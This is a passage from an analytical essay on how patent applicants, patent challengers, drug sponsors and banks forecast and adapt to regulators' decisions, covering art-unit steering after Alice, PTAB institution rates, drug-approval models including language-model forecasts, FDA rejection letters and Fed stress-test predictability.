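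The pattern is hard to explain unless firms were forecasting how examiners would behave. A firm can have an innocent reason for citing a patent late, such as finding it late, but that reason should not depend on how strict the patent's examiner was. The firms probably relied on experience and simple records, because the applications are older than most of today's analytics tools. The evidence is observational and concerns the timing of citations, not the rewording of claims.

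### Redrafting after *Alice*

In *Alice Corp. v. CLS Bank*, decided in June 2014, the US Supreme Court held that a method for reducing risk in financial transactions was an abstract idea, and that running it on an ordinary computer did not make it patentable. Patent Progress found that nearly all of the resulting increase in rejections for ineligible subject matter came from business-method units. IPWatchdog's *Post-Alice, Allowances are a Rare Sighting in Business-Method Art Units* (2014) reports that allowances in those units fell from 24% of examiners' actions in January 2014 to 5% in July and 3% in October. These are not grant rates, because an application can receive several actions, but lawyers had little need for a predictive model to see that they should avoid those units.

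Some commentators openly advised applicants to steer their applications towards favourable art units. IPWatchdog's *Avoid the Patent Pit of Despair* (2020) calls the choice of art unit "nearly dispositive of whether a patent issues". IPWatchdog's *Changes in Patent Language to Ensure Eligibility Under Alice* (2017) describes doing this by emphasising the technical side of the invention in the title, the abstract and the first claim.

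It is harder to establish how many applicants followed the advice. Business-method applications fell by 52.4%, according to Managing IP's *US business method patent applications fall 52.4% after Alice*. Some of the missing applicants may have reworded their applications and reached other units, and others may have decided that filing was hopeless, but a count of filings in one class can't show how many did each.

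The 2017 IPWatchdog article also reports that the wording of patents changed after *Alice*, possibly because they contained more technical detail and more statements of the invention's benefits. But granted patents are a selected sample. If examiners began rejecting applications that lacked technical detail, the patents they granted would contain more of it on average, even if lawyers wrote applications the same way as before.

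Kesan and Wang (2020) also examined rejections and found that business-method applicants who filed after *Alice* received fewer eligibility rejections, which they attribute to learning. Whalen and Zingg, in *Innovating under Uncertainty*, found a similar recovery for patents on artificial intelligence. Of the applications filed in 2014 that received an eligibility rejection, only 40% became patents, compared with about 80% in other years. The rate for later filings soon returned to its old level.

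Whalen and Zingg conclude that applicants seem to absorb new legal standards quickly, but acknowledge that applicants may have claimed less or spent more to get the same result. Examiners may also have changed their behaviour, since the patent office issued new guidance on eligibility in April 2018 and January 2019, when examiners were probably still working on some of the applications filed in 2015 and 2016.

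Applicants therefore probably adjusted to *Alice*, but there is little causal evidence that steering works. None of this research compares two versions of the same application to see whether the new wording gets it to a more lenient unit and whether that raises its chance of a patent. A vendor could test this by giving its tool to randomly chosen lawyers and following their applications.

A redraft based on past grant rates can also go out of date before an examiner reads it. In August 2016, in *Electric Power Group v. Alstom*, an appeals court held that collecting, analysing and displaying information was abstract. Eligibility rejections then rose in Technology Center 2100, which examines computing applications and which *Alice* had barely affected. JD Supra's *Years After Alice* suggests that the two rulings may have affected the centre differently because different parts of the patent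 office had examined the disputed patents. A lawyer who steered an application to that centre in 2015 because of its good record could have met a much less receptive examiner a year later.

Mehrle proposed that the office counter steering by having people classify applications, merging art units and making transfers easier. The office instead automated more of the classification. IPWatchdog's *The USPTO's Increased Automation of Patent Assignments* (2022) welcomed the change, but Law360's *6 Ways to Guide Applications Under New Patent Classification* said the new classification scheme gave lawyers more opportunity to direct applications. The guidance to examiners may have done more to discourage steering, because applicants gain less from choosing a unit if all units apply the same standard. Whalen and Zingg cite the office's finding that uncertainty fell after the guidance in the technologies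 affected by *Alice*.

### Company reports written for machines

Research on company reports, unlike the patent studies, can use a known date when a scoring rule became public. In *How to Talk When a Machine Is Listening* (2023), Sean Cao, Wei Jiang, Baozhong Yang and Alan Zhang studied the annual and quarterly reports that American companies filed between 2003 and 2016. They used download records to estimate what share of each company's readers were computer programs. When expected machine downloads were one standard deviation higher, reports were 0.24 standard deviations easier for a program to process, for example because it could identify the tables.

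In 2011 the finance researchers Tim Loughran and Bill McDonald published a list of words that are negative in a financial context, which investors' programs came to use widely. Companies with many machine readers then cut back on the listed words, relative to negative words that appeared only in an older, general dictionary. A one-standard-deviation increase in machine downloads was associated with a drop of about 0.1 percentage points in the listed words' share of the text. The effect is small, but it followed the list's publication, which makes it hard to attribute to a general preference for positive language.

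The companies in this case are writing for investors rather than a regulator. Avoiding the word "loss" may earn a company a better score from a trading program, but no official is deciding whether to grant it anything. Investors who notice can also change their programs the next day, while a patent examiner has to keep applying the same statute. The study is good evidence that organisations write for a machine when they expect one to read their words, but it doesn't show that doing so would sway an examiner.

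### Who decides whether to hear a challenge

Like applicants, companies accused of infringing a patent try to predict the office's decisions. They can ask the Patent Trial and Appeal Board, the office's own tribunal, to cancel the patent. The usual procedure is *inter partes review*, in which the challenger argues that the invention was already known or obvious. The office first decides whether to *institute* the review, or agree to hear the challenge. It can refuse because the challenger has no reasonable likelihood of winning. It can also issue a *discretionary denial*, a refusal for reasons unrelated to the merits, such as a court case about the same patent.

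The law gives the director of the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) the decision whether to open a review of a challenged patent, but from 2012 every director left it to panels of three judges. In fiscal years 2022 to 2024 (October to September), the panels opened reviews on 66% to 68% of petitions, according to the USPTO's *PTAB Trial Statistics June 2026* (2026).

In February 2025 the acting director, Coke Morgan Stewart, withdrew guidance that had limited discretionary denials. In March she took over decisions on whether to issue such denials and widened the grounds for them. One new ground, "settled expectations", let her reject a challenge because the patent had long been in force. RPX's *PTAB Institution Rates Dropped in 2025 Amid Discretionary Denial Expansion* reports that the institution rate fell from 68% in the first quarter of 2025 to 42% in the second and 23% in the third.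 Cook, Sloan and Johnson counted 620 discretionary decisions between May and October, 61% of them denials.

Her successor, John Squires, also took over decisions on the merits. In *Director Institution of AIA Trial Proceedings*, Squires (2025) told the judges that he would make every institution decision himself from 20 October. According to Morgan Lewis' *From Stewart to Squires* (2026), he used short notices for routine cases and kept fuller written decisions for important or complex ones. Outsiders therefore had fewer written explanations to learn from just as the decision-maker changed.

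Squires accepted no petitions in his first weeks, which is why the subtitle of Patently-O's *An Era of No* (2025) refers to a "0% institution rate". Morgan Lewis' *First Institutions Under Squires* (2025) reports that he had accepted 13 by 18 December. Yet Johnson's *PTAB Statistics Through Two Months of FY 2026* gives an official rate of 36% for November, with 51 petitions accepted in that month alone, probably because panels were still deciding petitions they had received before Squires took over. If so, a model fitted to November's figures would have averaged Squires' decisions with those of panels that decided very differently.

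The grounds continued to change in 2026. In March Squires added factors concerning US manufacturing and small businesses, according to Crowell & Moring's *New USPTO Memorandum Adds Domestic Manufacturing and Small Business Factors* (2026). In May he set out his principles in a precedential decision, *Magnolia Medical Technologies v. Kurin*. That made him easier to predict, but Kass counted 24 reviews that he had first cleared on discretionary grounds and later decided he should have denied (*Squires' Institution Flips Are Increasing Uncertainty At PTAB*, 2026). Since 16 November 2026 panels have again decided the merits, while Squires still decides the discretionary questions.

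### Scoring the old forecast

Suppose a forecaster kept giving every petition a 68% chance of institution, the rate in fiscal 2024. In the nine months to June 2026, the office instituted 314 petitions and denied 509. The forecaster's Brier score over all 823 would be (314 × 0.32² + 509 × 0.68²)/823, or 0.33. The last column of the table gives the score of a forecaster who knew each period's rate in advance.

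| Period | Petitions instituted | Brier score, forecasting 68% | Brier score, forecasting the actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2024 | 68% | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Fiscal 2025 | 50% | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| July to September 2025 | 23% | 0.38 | 0.18 |
| October 2025 to June 2026 | 38% | 0.33 | 0.24 |

From 2025, forecasts based on the old rate scored worse than giving every petition a 50% chance, which requires no information and scores 0.25. The accuracy of always predicting institution fell from 68% to 38%.

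A forecaster who retrained on the latest data and switched to the 23% rate of summer 2025 would still have scored 0.26 over the following nine months, slightly worse than predicting 50% every time.

By September 2026 Squires was allowing 85% of petitions to proceed to a decision on the merits. In the nine months to June, the office accepted 75% of the petitions it decided on the merits or other non-discretionary grounds. If the panels accept the same share, the overall acceptance rate will be about 64%. The forecaster who never updated will then be nearly right again, although the set of petitions will be much smaller and differently chosen.

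### How challengers responded

USPTO's *PTAB Trial Statistics FY 25 Q3 Outcome Roundup* (2025) counts 1,079 petitions filed between October 2024 and June 2025. Challengers filed 395 in the same months a year later, a drop of 63%. RPX's *AIA Review Petitions Plummeted in Q4 Following Changes Limiting IPR* (2026) counts 194 petitions in the last three months of 2025, which leaves about 200 for the first half of 2026. The drop in petitions doesn't necessarily mean an equal drop in challenges, because a challenger who doesn't file can still argue in court that the patent is invalid.

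Those who did file had new ways to make a petition more attractive. They could promise not to repeat their arguments in court, a type of stipulation that Morgan Lewis discusses in its advice on the first petitions Squires accepted. From November 2025 they could also submit a declaration describing how they had searched for earlier inventions. According to WilmerHale's *PTAB/USPTO Update* (2025), the declaration counts in a petition's favour, especially if it reveals search methods that the office itself could use.

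Patent owners filed more infringement suits in 2025 than in any other year of the past decade, and lawyers quoted in Law360's *New Patent Suits Surge As PTAB Challenges Get Tougher* thought the new policies were a likely reason. An owner whose patent is harder to challenge has more to gain by suing.

Squires and Duffy (2026) report in *Returning Merits-Based Considerations to PTAB* that discretionary denials fell from about 60% of petitions in June 2025 to 15% in September 2026. They credit challengers for the drop, concluding that the parties "have adapted" to the published principles. But the rate would also have fallen if challengers had stopped filing weak petitions without improving the others, or if Squires had become more lenient.

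Fewer filings could account for the whole fall in the denial rate, but only if challengers were very good at predicting the director's decisions. Suppose the director would deny 60 of every 100 petitions filed at the old volume. If filings drop by 63%, 37 remain. For 15% of those to be denied, challengers must still file about six of the 60 petitions he would deny and 31 of the 40 he would let through. They would have to hold back nine in ten of the first group but fewer than a quarter of the second. Published criteria and expensive lawyers make that possible, but it seems likely that the petitions also improved somewhat or that Squires became somewhat more lenient.

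The early part of the recovery can't be explained by challengers choosing different patents to challenge. Crouch (2026), in *The Thaw Begins?*, found that the institution rate rose from a low of around 15% in August and September 2025 to between 35% and 55% by January. The office usually takes about six months to decide on a petition, so most of the petitions it decided around the new year were filed in the summer, before Squires took over. Challengers could still add a promise or a declaration to those petitions, but they could no longer change which patents they were challenging.

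Challengers were reacting to new rules as well as to their odds of success, and the office's figures don't separate the two influences. Some may have used a statistical model, but a lawyer who had read the March 2025 memorandum and the summer's denial rates would have made much the same forecast without one.

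## Forecasting drug approvals when sponsors choose what to submit

Drug companies choose which candidates to submit for approval, much as companies that challenge patents can hold back a weak petition. A drug's *sponsor*, usually the company developing it, first tests it in people, typically in three phases. Phase 1 trials mainly check safety, phase 2 trials look for signs that the drug works, and phase 3 trials test it on many more patients. After these trials, the sponsor can ask the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for permission to sell the drug. Sponsors usually give up before that point, so the FDA rules on a small and carefully chosen share of the drugs that enter trials.

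### Three meanings of success

A forecast that a drug will succeed can refer to a trial, the drug's whole development or a finished application. A trial succeeds if it meets its *endpoint*, a result the sponsor specified in advance, such as longer survival than on a placebo. A drug starting trials succeeds only if it gets through all of them, its sponsor applies for approval and the agency grants it. For a finished application, success depends only on the agency's decision.

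The same drug can therefore have very different forecasts for trial success and approval. AppliedXL, an AI company that monitors biomedical data, gave the breast cancer drug giredestrant a 61% chance of meeting its trial's endpoint and a 91% chance of approval, according to Integrity Research's *AppliedXL Partners with Kalshi to Launch Biotech Prediction Markets Pilot*. AppliedXL stopped updating the first forecast when the trial reported its results, while the second was still active.

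The base rates differ even more. In *Predicting drug approvals*, Siah, Kelley and colleagues (2021) followed 6,901 drug-disease pairs from phase 2, of which 11.5% ended in approval. For applications that reach their decision day, *Evolving with Open Worlds* (2026), a paper on an AI forecasting system, uses an approval rate of about 85% for the year to September 2026. If both rates applied to the same drugs, sponsors would file for only about 14 of every 100 that reached phase 2. This estimate is rough because the rates come from different years and the first counts approval in any country. But a patient in a phase 2 trial who relied on the 85% rate would overestimate the drug's chances of approval about sevenfold.

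### The MIT model

The best-known statistical model of approvals comes from *Machine Learning with Statistical Imputation for Predicting Drug Approvals*, by Lo, Siah and Wong of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (2017; journal version 2019). They used data from 2003 to 2015 on several thousand drug-disease pairs in 15 disease groups, with more than 140 features of each drug and its trials. The most useful features were the trials' results, status, length and speed of enrolment, whether the drug already had approval for another disease, and the sponsor's track record.

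Many of the drug records were incomplete. Analysts usually delete such records, but this could remove a larger share of failures than approvals, because sponsors may report less about drugs that fail. Suppose 100 of 1,000 drugs win approval, and records are complete for 90 of the approved drugs but only 450 of the 900 failures. Deleting the incomplete records would raise the approval rate from 10% to 17%. Lo and colleagues instead used *imputation*, which keeps every drug in the data by estimating missing values from the information that is present, and found that it outperformed deletion. Imputation still relies on the assumption that the recorded features account for why other values are missing.

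The model's AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) was 0.78 when it forecast approval from phase 2 and 0.81 from phase 3. The AUC is the probability that the model gave a randomly chosen approved drug a higher score than a randomly chosen drug that failed. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect ranking 1.

AUC measures only how well forecasts rank the drugs, so an AUC of 0.78 doesn't mean that 78% of the forecasts were right. Halving every probability would leave the AUC unchanged but ruin the calibration. A company choosing which of ten drugs to fund may need only a ranking, but one deciding whether a single drug is worth $300 million needs an accurate probability.

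### When the company's decision counts as the outcome

Siah and colleagues describe an internal contest that Novartis held in 2019 and 2020, in which more than 50 teams tried to improve on the MIT model. The teams had to predict approval from phase 2 data, as a company would when deciding whether to pay for phase 3. They trained their models on drugs whose outcomes were known before 2016, and the organisers tested the models on 1,998 drug-disease pairs whose outcomes came later. Only 9.3% of those pairs ended in approval, so predicting failure every time would have been 91% accurate. The two best models had AUCs of 0.88 and 0.84, compared with 0.78 for the MIT method retrained on the same data.

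Some of the improvement came from an adjustment that Siah and colleagues acknowledge has little practical value. Drugs fail faster than they win approval, so almost every trial that finished after 2018 and had a known outcome was a failure. Both winning teams noticed this and lowered their forecasts for those trials.

They also found outcome leakage, because some features reflected a sponsor's decision to abandon the drug, which is one of the outcomes the model has to predict. Examples include a trial stopped because of changed priorities and the lack of an application for an international generic name.

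A drug counts as a failure in the data if its sponsor suspended or ended development, even if no regulator saw an application. A forecast of "approval" from phase 2 is therefore largely a forecast of what companies will do. If a sponsor abandons a drug because a model gave it a 5% chance of approval, the drug becomes another failure in the data and the forecast looks right. The forecast is self-fulfilling, and nobody finds out whether the drug would have worked. A model retrained on the new data will give similar drugs lower chances.

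### Language models and trial results

Newer models mostly predict trial results, and their scores can be hard to interpret. A 2026 review, *Artificial intelligence for clinical trial design, conduct, and analysis*, reports an F1 score of 0.847 on phase 3 trials for HINT, a model that combines a drug's chemistry with the disease and the trial's rules for admitting patients. If 70% of such trials succeeded, a forecaster who predicted success every time would score 0.82.

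*CT Open* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) introduces a platform where anyone can forecast trial results before they are public. Its two test sets contain trials whose first results appeared after 31 January 2025 and after 31 August 2025, respectively. Results often become public long before a sponsor posts them officially, so the researchers used language models to search the web, including press releases and blogs, for earlier mentions. They then checked 50 trials by hand and found one doubtful case, a LinkedIn post with a blurry photograph of a conference poster.

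The table gives *balanced accuracy*, which is the average of a forecaster's accuracy on each possible answer. A forecaster who always gives the same answer to yes-or-no questions therefore scores 50%.

| Forecaster | Does the drug beat the comparison treatment? January set | August set | Does the trial meet its endpoint? January set | August set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 64% | 62% | 72% | 66% |
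| Small neural network | 58% | 68% | 72% | 68% |
| GPT-5 | 71% | 74% | 78% | 58% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 69% | 74% | 80% | 58% |

The language models did better on the first kind of question, but on the August endpoint questions they scored well below much simpler methods. The January set had only about 80 endpoint questions and the August set about 150, so those scores are noisy. Showing the models the results of about 15 similar trials helped only a little, and not consistently. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models, and these scores may not apply to them.

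Wang and colleagues suspect that Opus 4.5 recalled some of the January results, because its training data ran to August 2025. Its endpoint score fell by 22 points between the sets, but the score of GPT-5, which they did not flag as contaminated, fell by 19. Much of Opus 4.5's drop therefore probably came from harder questions or chance. *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* (2026) audits language models for the same problem when they predict whether phase 3 cancer trials are completed.

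Other language models forecast approval directly. In *DrugReasoner*, Ghaffarzadeh-Esfahani, Motahharynia and colleagues (2026) trained one to compare a molecule's structure with those of similar approved and unapproved compounds. A company could use such a forecast before any trial. But a molecule's structure is the same whatever disease the company wants to treat, and a drug can fail against one disease and win approval for another.

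### Forecasting an application on file

*Evolving with Open Worlds* includes a worked example in which an AI system forecasts an FDA decision on zilurgisertib, a drug for a rare disease in which soft tissue turns to bone. The decision was due by Saturday 26 September 2026. Two days before that deadline, the system had to forecast what would be public by Friday night. It started from the 85% base rate, adjusted for the details of the case, and reached 62% for approval, 34% for rejection and 4% for an extension.

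The system then accounted for the sponsor not having announced anything yet. It put the probability of this silence at 0.85 if the agency was going to approve the drug and 0.95 if it was going to reject it, which lowered the chance of approval to 59%. It then multiplied this by a 93% chance that an approval would be public by the deadline, which gave about 55%. The steps are sensible, but one forecast cannot show whether the system is calibrated. Broader tests of AI forecasters don't settle this either. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) groups an FDA approval with IMF loan reviews and a British sentencing bill, so a score for that group is weak evidence of how well a system forecasts drug approvals.

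Prediction markets also forecast approvals, through the prices of contracts that people trade. In July 2026 the betting platform Kalshi launched 13 contracts on drug trials and approvals with AppliedXL. An approval contract pays $1 if the FDA approves the drug and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 82 cents implies a chance of about 82%. Benzinga's *Kalshi Will Let Traders Bet on FDA Drug Approvals* (2026) reports that a contract on Camurus' drug Oclaiz, traded on Kalshi's rival Polymarket, fell from 82 cents to zero overnight in June when the FDA rejected the drug. About 18 in 100 contracts at that price should fail even if the prices are accurate, so this rejection doesn't show that the forecast was bad. Checking the markets' calibration would require the prices and outcomes of all their contracts, including the uneventful ones.

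Polymarket analysed its own markets and found that seven of nine rejections were due to problems at factories rather than with the drugs. Camurus' second rejection followed an inspection of another company's plant. If this pattern holds more widely, a model that uses only trial results will miss most of the rejections that remain after sponsors drop drugs with poor results.

### When sponsors drop the weaker applications

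A good forecast can look useless if sponsors use it to decide what to file. Suppose there are 100 possible applications. The true chance of approval is 0.8 for 50 of them and 0.4 for the other 50, and a model identifies each group correctly. If sponsors file all 100, the agency approves 40 from the stronger group and 20 from the weaker one, an approval rate of 60%. If sponsors see the forecasts and file only the stronger 50, the agency approves 40, a rate of 80%.

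| Invented applications | All 100 filed | Only the stronger 50 filed |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | 60% | 80% |
| Accuracy, always predicting approval | 60% | 80% |
| Accuracy, model | 70% | 80% |
| Brier score, base-rate forecast | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| Brier score, model | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| AUC, model | 0.71 | 0.50 |

The model's accuracy and Brier score improve, although its forecasts are the same as before. A base-rate forecast now does just as well, and the model's AUC falls to 0.5 because it gives every remaining application the same probability. The model caused the improvement, even though it appears to add nothing if we look only at filed applications. If sponsors stopped using it, the weaker applications would return and the approval rate would fall back to 60%.

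Real applications don't fall into two distinct groups, so a real model would still be able to rank the remaining ones to some extent. The effect is similar to the change in workers' win rate in court when those with weak suits settle, except that nobody compensates the patients who might have used a dropped drug. The agency would have approved 20 of the 50 dropped applications, and nobody will be able to tell from later data which ones they were.

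Sponsors are more likely to drop a drug before phase 3 than just before filing. Suppose approval would be worth $1 billion to a sponsor. If applying costs $20 million, filing is worthwhile when the chance of approval is above 2%. If a phase 3 programme costs $300 million, starting one is worthwhile only when the chance of eventual approval is above about 30%. A forecast of 40% would therefore rarely stop a sponsor that has finished its trials, unless rejection would harm the sponsor in other ways. Before phase 3, a small drop in the forecast could lead the sponsor to end the programme.

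### Who acts on the forecasts?

Siah and colleagues report that companies typically combine historical approval rates with informal discussion of a drug's particular risks when deciding what to fund. A statistical model might therefore lead some of them to drop drugs, but neither the MIT research nor the Novartis contest tracked whether any drug's sponsor acted on a forecast.

A sponsor might also redesign a trial to raise the drug's predicted chance of approval. In one of the winning Novartis models, drugs were more likely to succeed if their phase 2 trials had enrolled more patients than average for the disease. Enrolling more patients makes it easier to detect a real benefit. But some programmes were small because the company had stopped after a disappointing first trial, so enlarging a trial would probably help less than the model implies. Like the worker redrafting his claim, the sponsor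 needs a conditional forecast, in this case of the drug's chances if the trial is enlarged.

Some selection takes place even after filing. Citeline's *US FDA Inconsistency?* notes that PTC Therapeutics withdrew its application for the drug Translarna after 12 years of trying to get it approved, and that the FDA has refused to review some other companies' applications. An approval rate calculated only from applications that reach a decision day leaves out both. PTC presumably expected to lose, but it could judge that from its own long experience with the agency and didn't need a predictive model.

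A forecast could lead investors to refuse to fund a drug, but Lo, one of the MIT researchers, says in MIT Sloan's *Using data science to forecast clinical trial outcomes* (2019) that better measures of risk should encourage more investment. Kalshi also says that its odds can help investors choose which drugs to fund, according to Michigan Public's *Kalshi and Polymarket bets on clinical trials criticized as 'ghastly'* (2026). But Fierce Biotech's *Betting on biotech*, from the same summer, puts the total at stake in all of Kalshi's biotech contracts at less than $50,000. Investors are unlikely to have decided whether to fund a drug based on prices in such a small market. Share prices often move by more than 10% on the day of an FDA decision, which shows that investors react to the decision but not that their earlier forecasts changed it.

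Volunteers and trial staff might react as well. Melinda Chu, a physician who used to help run trials, told Fierce Biotech that poor odds could discourage patients from enrolling. A small company that needs 20 patients to qualify for its next funding round might find only 16. Kalshi says it won't offer contracts on trials that are still recruiting, which should prevent this on its own platform. David Tsai, who runs trials at a biotech company, fears that someone with a bet on a trial could tamper with it. For example, a pharmacist might change the rate of an infusion. Neither Chu nor Tsai describes a case they have seen.

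Sponsors can also ask the agency for advice before they file. An official who says that one trial will not be enough is in effect forecasting their own agency's decision. The sponsor can respond by running a second trial, which would make the forecast of rejection self-defeating. This may well be the most influential forecast a sponsor receives, but the meeting minutes are private, so outsiders cannot count how often the advice changed an application. A model trained on decided applications learns only from those that sponsors filed after hearing the advice.

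### The rejection letters

When the FDA decides not to approve an application in its current form, it sends the sponsor a *complete response letter* listing the deficiencies and often suggesting how to fix them. For decades it generally kept these letters secret unless it later approved the drug, so sponsors chose what to reveal. Life Science Leader's *An Incomplete Response* recounts a 2015 analysis in which FDA researchers compared 61 letters with the sponsors' press releases. The press releases mentioned only 93 of the 687 reasons the letters gave for refusing approval. A model of rejections built from company announcements would therefore have left out most of the agency's reasons.

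On 10 July 2025 the FDA put more than 200 rejection letters in a public database. Eglovitch (2025), in *FDA publishes 200 complete response letters in transparency effort*, reports that most were already public but scattered among the files on individual drugs. The letters were a poor sample of rejections because they all concerned products the agency had since approved, so a model trained only on them would predict that every rejected drug eventually wins approval. Later that year the agency released 89 previously unpublished letters and said it would publish new ones as soon as it issued them.

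That policy has been unstable. The agency paused it in April 2026, after a law firm filed a petition on behalf of an unnamed drug manufacturer. It confirmed the pause in July, then posted 14 more letters within days, as Fierce Biotech reported. In October, the FDA's *Transparency Makes Modern Regulatory Science Stronger* (2026) still listed transparency among the agency's priorities. By 12 November, the agency seemed to have stopped posting letters again, according to Liu's *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures* (2026). Forecasters who rely on the letters therefore can't assume that a drug without a published letter wasn't rejected.

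Using one of these letters to predict the decision it explains would be outcome leakage, as with court judgments. But a letter can legitimately be used to forecast what happens when the same sponsor applies again. It may also help forecast the outcomes of other companies' applications, for example if it describes problems at a factory that makes several firms' drugs and the agency hasn't redacted the factory's name.

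Citeline's *Complete Response Letters* suggests that a cluster of rejections of rare-disease drugs, each supported by one trial plus other evidence, may show that the agency is becoming less flexible. A sponsor with a similar application could take that as a forecast and run a second trial. None of the statistical models or AI systems described above has a reported gain in accuracy from using complete response letters.

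Sponsors have responded to publication mainly by changing what they tell the public. Analysts quoted in BioSpace's *FDA’s CRL transparency policy is boosting biopharma accountability* say that companies have less room to give their own version of a rejection now that investors can read the agency's. The FDA also said that publication would help developers "avoid common missteps", according to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, and it has complained that companies repeat one another's mistakes because nobody shares the lessons. There is no good evidence yet that applications have improved. Many of the applications the agency decided in 2026 rely on trials that sponsors designed before the first letters appeared, so any effect on trial design would take years to show. Sponsors could check their factories sooner.

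Publication could also make the agency's private advice less useful. RAPS's *Expert* reports the lawyer Eva Temkin's argument that publishing letters about unapproved drugs breaks the FDA's own regulations, and a warning that it may hinder discussions with sponsors. If sponsors became less candid in those discussions, they would learn less about their own chances while learning more about other companies' rejections from the published letters, though nobody has measured either effect.

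## Bank stress tests and the secrecy of the regulator's model

When the FDA publishes a rejection letter, drug companies learn how its officials judged one application. Banks can learn much more about how the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, makes a decision, because it uses statistical models to set part of the capital that each large bank must hold. The Fed kept most details of those models secret until October 2025. Its officials feared that a bank with the full models could predict its capital requirement and rearrange its balance sheet to lower it, without becoming any safer.

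### From a scenario to a capital requirement

A bank's *capital* is the part of its funding that belongs to its shareholders. Losses reduce capital first, so a bank with more of it can lose more before it can't repay its depositors. Regulators look at the ratio of capital to *risk-weighted assets*, a total in which riskier loans count for more. In the annual stress test, the Fed estimates how far this ratio would fall in a severe recession.

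The test starts with a scenario. For 2026, the Federal Reserve (2026) announced one in which unemployment rises by almost 5.5 percentage points to 10%, house prices fall by about 30% and commercial property prices by 39%. It stressed that this was not a forecast. The Fed then enters the scenario, along with data on each bank's loans and trading positions, into its supervisory models, which project the bank's losses and revenue over about two years. Those projections give a path for the bank's capital ratio, and the lowest point on that path determines the *stress capital buffer*. The Federal Reserve's *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025) gives the formula:

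buffer = starting ratio − lowest projected ratio + four quarters of planned dividends (as a percentage of risk-weighted assets).

According to Particle News, the buffer must be at least 2.5%. It comes on top of a 4.5% minimum that applies to every bank in the test, and the largest banks also have a surcharge.

Suppose a bank has $500 billion of risk-weighted assets and $55 billion of capital, a ratio of 11%. The models project losses of $30 billion and net revenue of $17.5 billion, so the ratio falls to 8.5%. The bank plans to pay dividends of $2.5 billion, or 0.5% of its risk-weighted assets. Its buffer is 11 − 8.5 + 0.5 = 3%, and without a surcharge its total requirement is 7.5%, or $37.5 billion.

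Each dollar the bank cuts from its projected losses lowers this requirement by a dollar, until the buffer reaches its floor. The bank can cut projected losses by selling loans that would default in a recession, which is what the Fed wants, or by buying loans whose risk the models understate. Suppose the model correctly projects that one group of loans would lose 8% in the recession, but projects a 5% loss for another group that would lose 10%. If the bank moves $50 billion from the first group to the second, its projected losses and its requirement each fall by $1.5 billion, but the losses it would actually suffer rise by $1 billion.

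To find such a trade, the bank needs a conditional forecast of what the Fed would require if the bank held a different portfolio. If it has the models and the scenario, it can calculate this for any portfolio.

The bank can check its forecast of the Fed's stress test results every June, when the Fed publishes them. The Fed's projections are much harder to check, because the recession in the scenario usually doesn't happen. Kupiec argues in *A regulatory stress test to-do list* that little is known about how accurate the Fed's models are, and that secrecy keeps outsiders from finding out.

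### Results that repeat from year to year

Banks could predict much of the outcome even while the models were secret. Glasserman and Tangirala (2015), in *Are the Federal Reserve's Stress Test Results Predictable?*, used the published results of the 2009, 2012, 2013 and 2014 tests for the 18 banks that took part in all four. For each bank and type of loan, they compared the projected dollar loss with that in the previous test. The correlation was 0.96 between 2012 and 2013 and 0.99 between 2013 and 2014.

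These figures overstate how much anyone could predict, because they partly measure the banks' size. In 2014 projected loan losses ranged from $0.5 billion at one bank to $55.5 billion at another. A bank with twenty times as many mortgages as another will have larger mortgage losses every year, whatever the scenario. Glasserman and Tangirala therefore also compared loss rates (projected losses as a percentage of loans) and found weaker correlations.

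| Type of loan | Correlation of loss rates, 2012 and 2013 | 2013 and 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Credit cards | 0.66 | 0.98 |
| Commercial property | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| First mortgages | 0.53 | 0.70 |
| Business loans | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Second mortgages | 0.10 | 0.41 |
| All types together | 0.58 | 0.74 |

The correlations rose for every type of loan, but by 2014 the previous year's loss rates accounted for 96% of the variation between banks in credit card losses and only 17% in second mortgage losses. These shares are the squares of the correlations. One outlier, a 49.8% loss rate on Goldman Sachs's small holding of business loans in 2013, lowers the correlations for all types together. Without it, they are 0.84 and 0.90.

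The 2014 test included two recession scenarios, one harsher than the other. At almost every bank, the harsher scenario raised the loss rates on all types of loan in nearly the same way. At Bank of America, they were all a little more than 25% higher. Each scenario consisted of 28 economic variables over nine quarters, or 252 numbers, so one could have hurt mortgages and the other credit cards. Glasserman and Tangirala suspected that the uniform pattern came from the testing process and did not reflect how real losses would behave.

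Glasserman and Tangirala thought predictable results were less informative. The 2009 test had helped to calm the financial crisis partly because investors learned something new about the banks, but by 2014 they apparently no longer did. After allowing for the market as a whole, Glasserman and Tangirala found no significant correlation between a bank's projected loss rate and its share price movement the next day. This is weaker evidence than the loss figures, because with only 17 banks a correlation has to reach about 0.48 to be statistically significant, and because the Fed announced on the same afternoon that Citigroup had failed a separate review of its capital planning.

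We should expect a good test to be somewhat predictable. If a bank's loans barely change in a year, its capital requirement arguably shouldn't change much either. Glasserman and Tangirala accepted this but worried that banks would adapt to one familiar test and build up risks it did not cover. They suggested using more scenarios and varying them in kind as well as severity.

Their findings and the banks' later complaint that the test was too unpredictable can both be right, because the buffer depends on a small difference between large numbers. In the example above, a 5% increase in projected losses, from $30 billion to $31.5 billion, raises the buffer from 3% to 3.3%, an increase of a tenth. A bank could therefore predict its losses quite well and still make a costly error in predicting its buffer. Last year's results also give it little help in predicting the effect of changing its portfolio.

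### Do banks adjust to the test?

Banks in the test seem to change their lending. Acharya, Berger and Roman found in 2018 that tested American banks lent less, particularly to riskier borrowers. A bank that lends less to risky borrowers because of the test may really have become safer, so this finding alone does not show gaming. To show gaming, a researcher would have to find that projected losses fell while the underlying risk did not.

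In the European Union's stress tests, banks run the regulators' scenario through their own models. *Modeling Your Stress Away*, by Niepmann and Stebunovs, compares banks' projected credit losses in the 2014 and 2016 tests and separates the effects of the new scenario from those of changes in the banks' models. Model changes reduced projected losses most at the banks that the new scenario would otherwise have hurt most. Honest improvements to the models probably would not follow that pattern.

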